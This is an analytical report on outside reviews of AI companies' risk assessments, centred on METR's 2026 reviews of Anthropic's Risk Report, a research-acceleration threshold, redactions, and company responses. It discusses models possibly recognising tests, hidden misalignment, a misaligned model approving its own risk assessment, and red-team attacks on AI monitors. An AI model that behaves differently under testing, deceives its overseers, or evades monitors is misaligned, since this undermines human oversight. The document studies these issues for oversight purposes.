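| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Testing, and possible links to secret intelligence | Public funds | By agreement with companies | Little of their own, though a regulator can have it |
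| Internal teams, such as Alignment Stress-Testing | Best knowledge of the company's systems | The company pays them | Usually the fullest | None over the executives |

Governments can supply the power that the others lack, but their testing institutes do not automatically have it. Anthropic lists its work with the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among its voluntary commitments. The European AI Office has legal powers but few staff, and it already pays METR for technical help. A regulator that obtained the documents and hired experts like METR's to interpret them would answer Gyges's objection about authority, but not the one about friendships.

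Evidence could change how much weight each kind of evaluator deserves. The case for nonprofits would be much stronger if one publicly rejected a company's main conclusion and kept its access. If Accenture did the same and still had its sales partnership a year later, that would strengthen the case for professional firms more than any statement about their integrity. The case for government institutes would be stronger if they obtained, and had the staff to understand, evidence that a company had refused to give anyone else. For internal teams, the most useful evidence would be records of how often their objections changed executives' decisions.

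A company could also compare evaluators by writing a realistic risk assessment with several deliberate errors, such as an omitted pathway, an overconfident survey result and a false statement about training. It could give the assessment separately to a nonprofit, a consulting firm, a government institute and its own reviewers. The number of errors each found would measure skill but not willingness to report unwelcome findings, because nobody would lose a contract for finding an error the company had planted.

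## The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, and METR responded with three documents. On October 20 it published a short review of the section on misalignment. On November 5 it published both a review of the section on automated research and its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR saw far more of Anthropic's evidence when preparing the November documents, but it could publish only part of what it learned.

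The Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests. It also raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in the filters that catch dangerous requests. METR's reviews did not cover the weapons risks.

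| | Misalignment review | Automated research review | Acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | Is the risk from automated research low? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models, and is AI the cause? |
| Evidence METR saw | The internal Risk Report only | Public and private versions of the report, plus extensive internal data | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
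| Conclusion | The risk is low | The risk was low | About twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI |
| Main disagreement | Anthropic's methodology | Whether the models had crossed a warning threshold | Little over the conclusions |
| Publication terms | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | Anthropic could redact | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

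### A review of the report alone

The misalignment section deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". Its argument has eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should cause little harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
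4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, should also cause little harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the pervasive kind in claim 3.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

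The overall risk depends heavily on claim 3, because Anthropic has only modest confidence in its safeguards if that claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pervasively misaligned model would certainly attempt a catastrophe and that safeguards would stop it 60% of the time. A 1% chance that Anthropic has missed such a model would then mean a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, and a 5% chance would mean a 2% chance of catastrophe. Words like "very unlikely" could describe either figure.

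Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence. It judges that its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make undetected pervasive misalignment unlikely. It judges that its experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models and its examination of how it trained the current models each make such misalignment only somewhat unlikely. No single kind of evidence is enough for a rating of "very unlikely", so the conclusion relies on combining them.

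That is reasonable if the four would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This could undermine the tests of current models and anything learned about earlier models from similar tests, much as one fault could disable several of the control rods in the reactor study.

Claim 7 is about completeness, the quality that matters most in a threat model. Anthropic spends about two pages on it, compared with about 12 on claim 3. The section includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well catch errors in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence against hidden misalignment, since a misaligned model might approve the assessment too.

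Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new arrangements for embedded evaluators, and they worked only from the internal report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its claims support its conclusion, but they have to take the underlying facts on trust. In 2025 METR asked for details behind an answer that had looked reassuring, which led Anthropic to correct a mistake about training. A review of the report alone is much less likely to uncover such a mistake, so METR's agreement in October is weaker support for Anthropic than its agreement the year before.

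After feedback from Anthropic, METR made small wording changes and improved some of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions. It expects different terms for future reviews.

### A threshold set at a factor of two

METR and Anthropic disagreed in the spring, partly about a staff survey on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. METR (2026) also objected that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could replace anyone. By July, Anthropic's policy included a threshold for the pace of progress, and the new dispute was about whether the company had reached it.

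The threshold is observed or expected progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the normal rate is the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

In the public Risk Report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production systems and that AI was making its research significantly faster. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

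The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. The company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two.

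METR concluded that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, but it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The two positions are consistent because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high.

One piece of evidence that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold is its own estimate, which was below two and which it thought was probably too high. METR also says the increase may look larger than it is, because factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and Anthropic's progress before then may have been unusually slow.

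The slow period matters because Anthropic's policy uses as its baseline the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the policy's baseline was 10% higher than METR's, progress at twice METR's baseline would be only about 1.8 times the policy's.

One argument that Anthropic had crossed the threshold is that nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The threshold also covers progress Anthropic expects, so a company that is almost at 2 and still accelerating may already meet it.

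Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. Anthropic's public statement compared the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI, but the threshold is based on how the overall pace compares with the past. In October METR estimated that the overall pace had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On those figures, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). Anthropic could therefore say truthfully that AI had not doubled its speed, even if its overall pace had doubled.

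METR's reading seems closer to the purpose of the threshold. Anthropic's private estimate was too close to two, and too uncertain, to support an unqualified public statement that the figure was below two. Neither readers nor reviewers could have known this from the public report alone. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the comparison, since it had the right to redact non-public information.

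Anthropic disclosed on November 10 that it had met the threshold. That disclosure rested partly on expectations for future models, so it does not settle whether Anthropic had already met the threshold by July 15.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's own assessment used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as its main public measure. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

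| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making nearly two years of progress in one. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the choice of method matters at least as much. An index has to assume how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed, because a few more correct answers could mean a small or a large improvement. Changing that assumption gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

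Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Scores for unreleased models made a large difference to the assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models continued the faster trend, which made a lasting change more plausible. METR placed them on the same timeline using the date when each became available to most Anthropic employees.

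METR did not ask for or receive permission to use these models itself. It worked from Anthropic's records, so it could check the analysis of the scores but did not produce the scores independently. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although Brinsa says the access exceeded METR's expectations.

Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning models answer nearly everything correctly and further improvement is hard to see. The benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks with gradable answers. According to AP (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR made a narrower claim because it was unsure how far the gains extended to open-ended work.

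Most of the METR team agreed with the estimate of about two. Their judgement also drew on evidence they could not publish.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. Its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration was a subjective guess with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement but now tried far more of them with AI's help.

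In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A person can write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run, so the company as a whole may have sped up much less.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, tried to connect the two numbers. The calculation is easiest to follow with the example in Anthropic's policy, in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, and doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain:

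1. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold. That is three normal years' worth, so researchers must find improvements three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that both matter equally and that the computing power for experiments stays on its old path. The rate of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
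3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that researchers may now need a speed-up of about ten times.

The estimate of ten is close to the employees' answer of 12, but the match is weak confirmation. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the required speed-up would be smaller if labour mattered more than experiments in step 2. METR was also already sceptical of people's estimates of their own productivity because of its randomised trials.

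### What faster research means for the risk

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, which supports its view that the risk was low in July. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

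Cotra went further and argued that the threshold had already been crossed. If better models speed up research, and that research produces better models sooner, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. This projection relies on a short and disputed trend and assumes that no new obstacle appears. Still, some forecasters had underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

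Faster progress also shortens the useful life of a risk assessment. METR published its review 16 weeks after July 15, the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice the old pace, then by the time readers learned that the July models were probably safe, its newest models could have differed from them as much as models more than seven months apart used to.

### What readers can check

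METR saw internal measures of each major stage of training, forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. Together, the table of evidence that METR published and the rest of the assessment leave readers with the following:

| Question | What readers can see | What METR could not describe publicly |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | AECI trends and the results of other analyses | Key intermediate measures |
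| How fast are training methods improving? | METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the increase comes from AI? | The 80% estimate, some staff comments and the Slack polls | Reasons for attributing most of the increase to AI |
| What might slow progress down? | METR's conclusion that it found no clear obstacle | Details of bottlenecks |
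| What will happen next? | General remarks about more autonomous work | Forecasts |

Readers can examine METR's treatment of the benchmark scores and compare it with trends in public models. They can object that 1.4 is a better estimate than 1.9, or that the earlier period was unusually slow, but they can't check why METR settled on about two overall despite such objections, because much of the evidence that persuaded METR is missing. The claim about bottlenecks is the hardest to evaluate, since even an expert would need to know which bottlenecks METR considered.

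The redactions also make it hard to learn from disagreements between evaluators. If another evaluator estimated 1.3, readers could not tell whether it had seen different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR disclosed several facts that help readers decide how far to trust it. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

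### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could speed up its rivals. This is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, which a competitor might use to decide which lines of research to copy. If faster AI development is dangerous, helping competitors catch up would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot judge whether each passage was sensitive enough to remove. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

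Anthropic accepted most of METR's alarming main finding about the company and did not use the redactions to hide it. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) told a UK House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with the conclusions and considered them serious. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of them matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

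McCandlish's agreement carries some weight because he is one of the two executives who normally approve Risk Reports. But it is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic and METR used the same internal records, and a mistake in those records could have misled both.

Outside commentators mostly accepted the central finding and objected to the secrecy. Lorica considered the result significant despite the redactions and the wide range of estimates. Brinsa was more concerned about delay, because a model can help build its successor inside the company before outsiders know it exists. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the assessment at all.

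In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had also welcomed the Risk Report itself, praising Anthropic for disclosing alarming information it did not have to reveal, on the assumption that it was not silently leaving out the worst. METR's comparison of the public and private versions of the Risk Report gives some reason for caution about that assumption, since Anthropic had expressed more doubt in private about an important question.

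A legislature might be able to check more than the public can. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full assessment and supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Commercial secrecy is a good reason not to publish every detail, but a weaker reason to stop a few legislators and expert advisers from reading the evidence in confidence. White's letter did not offer the Commons committee a confidential reading.

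## What companies did after the reviews

Anthropic told a UK parliamentary committee that it broadly agreed with METR's November 2026 findings. Whether a company changes what it does is a harder test of a review. Companies are publicly known to have corrected documents, run new tests and repaired some safeguards, but none is known to have delayed or restricted a model because a reviewer disputed its argument about risk.

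### The Belfer Center's count

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines how companies respond to outside findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the study in November 2026 through the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and then narrowed down their findings.

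| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under companies' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

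A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and the company publicly described the step and credited the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings received a qualifying response. Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on public policy and found them for 40 of the 211 adverse results, but only one of these involved binding action.

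The Belfer Center study supports only the conclusion that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted. The 86% doesn't measure how often companies do nothing, because the team could not see unpublished responses. A company might fix a weakness quietly to avoid advertising it to attackers, or fix it without mentioning who found it. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, for example, the true share with a response would be 57%, not 14%.

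The study also covers testing better than validation. An objection that a threat model leaves out a pathway is not a test result, so it would probably not be among the 211. Correcting a risk report or running a better experiment would not count as one of the steps a company took in response. Finding out what happened to such objections requires following them individually.

### What became of eight requests

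Most of the requests below come from METR, which has published its recommendations in enough detail to trace. The "status" column reflects public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Request | Latest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic should document incidents and share them with reviewers (October 2025) | Anthropic's July 2026 policy plans central logs and public reports of notable findings | Partly adopted |
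| Anthropic should test its monitors (October 2025) | METR attacked some of them in early 2026, and the August 2026 Risk Report has a section on monitor tests | Partly adopted |
| Anthropic should predict models' performance in advance (October 2025) | METR asked for testable predictions again in March 2026 | Unknown since March |
| Anthropic should run a larger, more neutral staff survey (May 2026) | Informal staff polls on a different question | Unknown |
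| Anthropic should report early signs of faster progress, such as algorithmic efficiency (May 2026) | METR saw such estimates by November but could not publish them | Partly adopted |
| Anthropic should give up its general veto over METR's reviews (May 2026) | Anthropic had only redaction rights over the November review | Adopted |
| OpenAI should state its criteria for a "High" model (2025) | OpenAI said it had thresholds but did not share them | Partly adopted |
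| OpenAI should drop ProtocolQA from its threshold decision (2025) | OpenAI published its reasons for keeping the test | Declined |

A status of "adopted" means that the company did what the reviewer asked, whether or not the request was the reason. The company's reason is much harder to establish.

The request about incidents came from a weakness in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage argument. Anthropic had treated its failure to find any concerning incidents as reassuring, and METR replied that this would be more convincing if the company put more effort into gathering and recording them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fault that illustrates the problem. The Next Web reported that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the biological weapons filters and the logging on contractors' chats, so a lack of logged incidents would not have been evidence that those chats were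 safe.

Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

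In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it will log all critical AI development activities and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It plans to publish noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports. If carried out, this would cover more activity than METR had asked about, but publishing noteworthy findings would not give reviewers a full list of incidents to check.

Tests of the monitors have gone further. METR had recommended trying them on models deliberately made to misbehave, or on known incidents. During the 2025 review, it considered using its own collection of agent misbehaviour, but concluded with Anthropic's researchers that the examples did not match the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its staff, David Rein, had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for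 AI agents. Rein also produced examples of covert attacks by agents. Anthropic's August Risk Report has about three pages on evaluations of the company's automated monitoring. This is real progress on the recommendation, though Rein's exercise covered only some of the systems and used a human attacker.

Anthropic was slower to act on the request for predictions. In October, METR had asked it to forecast what each model would be able to do, so that surprises would show up as errors. Five months later, in its review of the argument about Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again asked for predictions that could turn out wrong. It also repeated its requests for evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities and for experiments on whether a model could learn to hide its reasoning. Anthropic may have done some of this work without publishing it, but METR evidently had not seen enough.

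The staff survey is the least certain case. In May 2026, METR asked for a larger sample, better wording and a description of how much access each person had had to the model. The emoji polls that METR described in November were about how much AI sped up people's work, so they don't show whether Anthropic improved the original survey. Anthropic also changed its threshold in July, and even a perfect survey about replacing one entry-level researcher would not show whether a model meets the new threshold.

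METR had asked Anthropic to report figures on algorithmic efficiency, and by November METR had seen estimates of algorithmic progress. It could not publish them because of Anthropic's redactions, so the recommendation helped inform the reviewer but mostly failed to inform the public.

METR got roughly the publication rights it wanted. In October, the company under review could still veto publication of the work by Jurkovic and colleagues, but for the November review of automated research, METR reported that the company under review could only redact.

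OpenAI's case shows why a company's own summary isn't enough. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that the reviewers of its gpt-oss experiments had pointed out gaps relevant to its decision, "which were addressed" through their feedback. But in an account published on October 23, METR had counted fewer than half of its recommendations as implemented. OpenAI's November post described how the review worked but still did not give the criteria for the "High" threshold.

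### Four kinds of response

The mildest response is to correct the text. Anthropic's 2025 correction about training pressure is the clearest example because the company credited METR's questions. The 2026 corrections are harder to confirm. In March, METR expected Anthropic to update its public sabotage report to match the revised version METR had read. In May, it expected similar changes to the Risk Report, including a correction to the survey result. These expectations don't establish that Anthropic made the changes, so readers who want to know have to compare the versions themselves.

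Companies have also gathered new evidence, as OpenAI did when it corrected and extended its biology tests for gpt-oss. This is more valuable than changing the wording, because the new results could have contradicted OpenAI's conclusion.

A review can also lead to a change in a safeguard. Rein found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic, and METR reported that some had since been patched. None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report. Rein was attacking the safeguards rather than reviewing the argument, and attacks probably lend themselves to such changes because they reveal specific flaws that engineers can fix. The closest equivalent among reviews of an argument is METR's 2025 work on sabotage, which Anthropic says sped up some changes in how it trained newer models.

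The patches might not count in the Belfer Center's study, because METR described them publicly and the study's definition requires the company to do so.

No company is publicly known to have delayed or restricted a model, the strongest response, because of a review of its risk argument. Companies have slowed down for other reasons. The slower training that Cotra mentions at OpenAI and Anthropic followed misalignment incidents. Other people can often see an incident, and it is harder to dispute than a reviewer's doubt about an inference.

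The absence of delays is weak evidence that companies would ignore a reviewer. In each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments, METR agreed that the risk was low, so it never gave the company a reason to withdraw a model. Most of the reviews also began after the model's release, too late to delay it. Stronger evidence would come from seeing whether a company still released a model after a reviewer rejected its main conclusion.

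### What companies publish now

OpenAI's account of gpt-oss is the closest thing to a public list of reviewers' findings and a company's answers. OpenAI explained why it declined urgent requests, and METR was able to publish its own count alongside. But the list covers only one release of two models. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to use such reviews in other cases where outsiders can't practically run the tests themselves.

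Anthropic publishes more of its argument, and its Risk Reports set out claims that a reviewer can grade individually. But its policy does not require it to answer reviewers, so a detailed objection in one document may have no reply in the next.

The public knows less about Google and Meta because METR put its findings on each company in its spring 2026 study into private reports. Outsiders therefore cannot link specific weaknesses at either company to specific fixes.

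System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, do not fill the gap. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations that companies cited in 75 cards and finds that 68% were internal. That leaves about 166 by outsiders, some of whom received funding from the developers they helped to evaluate. Brundage and colleagues found that the cards vary widely in how they describe outsiders' work and often leave out the methods.

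Company rankings don't necessarily measure whether companies fix the problems that reviews find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranks it first in five of six areas. OpenAI ranks first in the sixth, risk assessment, partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations, but a company can run many evaluations without fixing the problems it finds.

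### A usable record of findings

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. A simple record of reviewers' main objections and the responses to them could meet much of this need. US nuclear regulators already published such a record with NUREG-1150.

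The table shows what such a record would contain, using METR's objection to the staff survey. The owner and deadline are invented.

| Entry | Why it is needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Both sides must agree on what the problem is | The lowest answer, "<50%", cannot show that the risk is very low |
| Severity | A long list of small fixes can hide a serious gap | Significant, in METR's judgement |
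| Owner | Someone must be responsible for the answer | The head of the team that runs the survey |
| Deadline | A correction may come too late to affect a decision | Before the next Risk Report |
| Company's answer | Readers can judge a refusal only if they know the reason | Accept, accept in part or decline, with reasons |
| Check of closure | The company may think it has fixed something when it hasn't | The reviewer reads the new form and the raw counts |

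The reviewer should rate the severity of each problem, because the company has an interest in calling it minor. The company could record any disagreement next to the rating. Someone other than the person responsible for the fix should also check it, ideally the reviewer who raised the problem. The two versions of METR's March and May 2026 reviews already separate the objections that Anthropic's changes would resolve from those that would remain, which is part of checking a fix.

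A deadline tied to an event would suit AI better than a calendar date. If a reviewer doubts that monitors can catch a deceptive model, the company should answer before it gives a more capable model the same access. Each entry should also name the models it covers, because a fix that worked for one model may fail for its successor. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk.

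Such a record would help attackers if it publicly listed open vulnerabilities, so for those the company could publish only the number, the severity and the date of each repair, and share the other details with the reviewer. Companies might also rush to close easy items to improve their totals. OpenAI's figure of 11 recommendations out of 22 is not very informative by itself, because one unanswered question about the "High" threshold may matter more than several improved tests.

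Anthropic could keep a record of this kind in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it publishes under its policy. The Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress openly. Anthropic chooses the goals, and they are not binding commitments. If it added reviewers' unresolved findings to the Roadmap and let the reviewers do the grading, outsiders could see which objections had led to changes and which were still unanswered.
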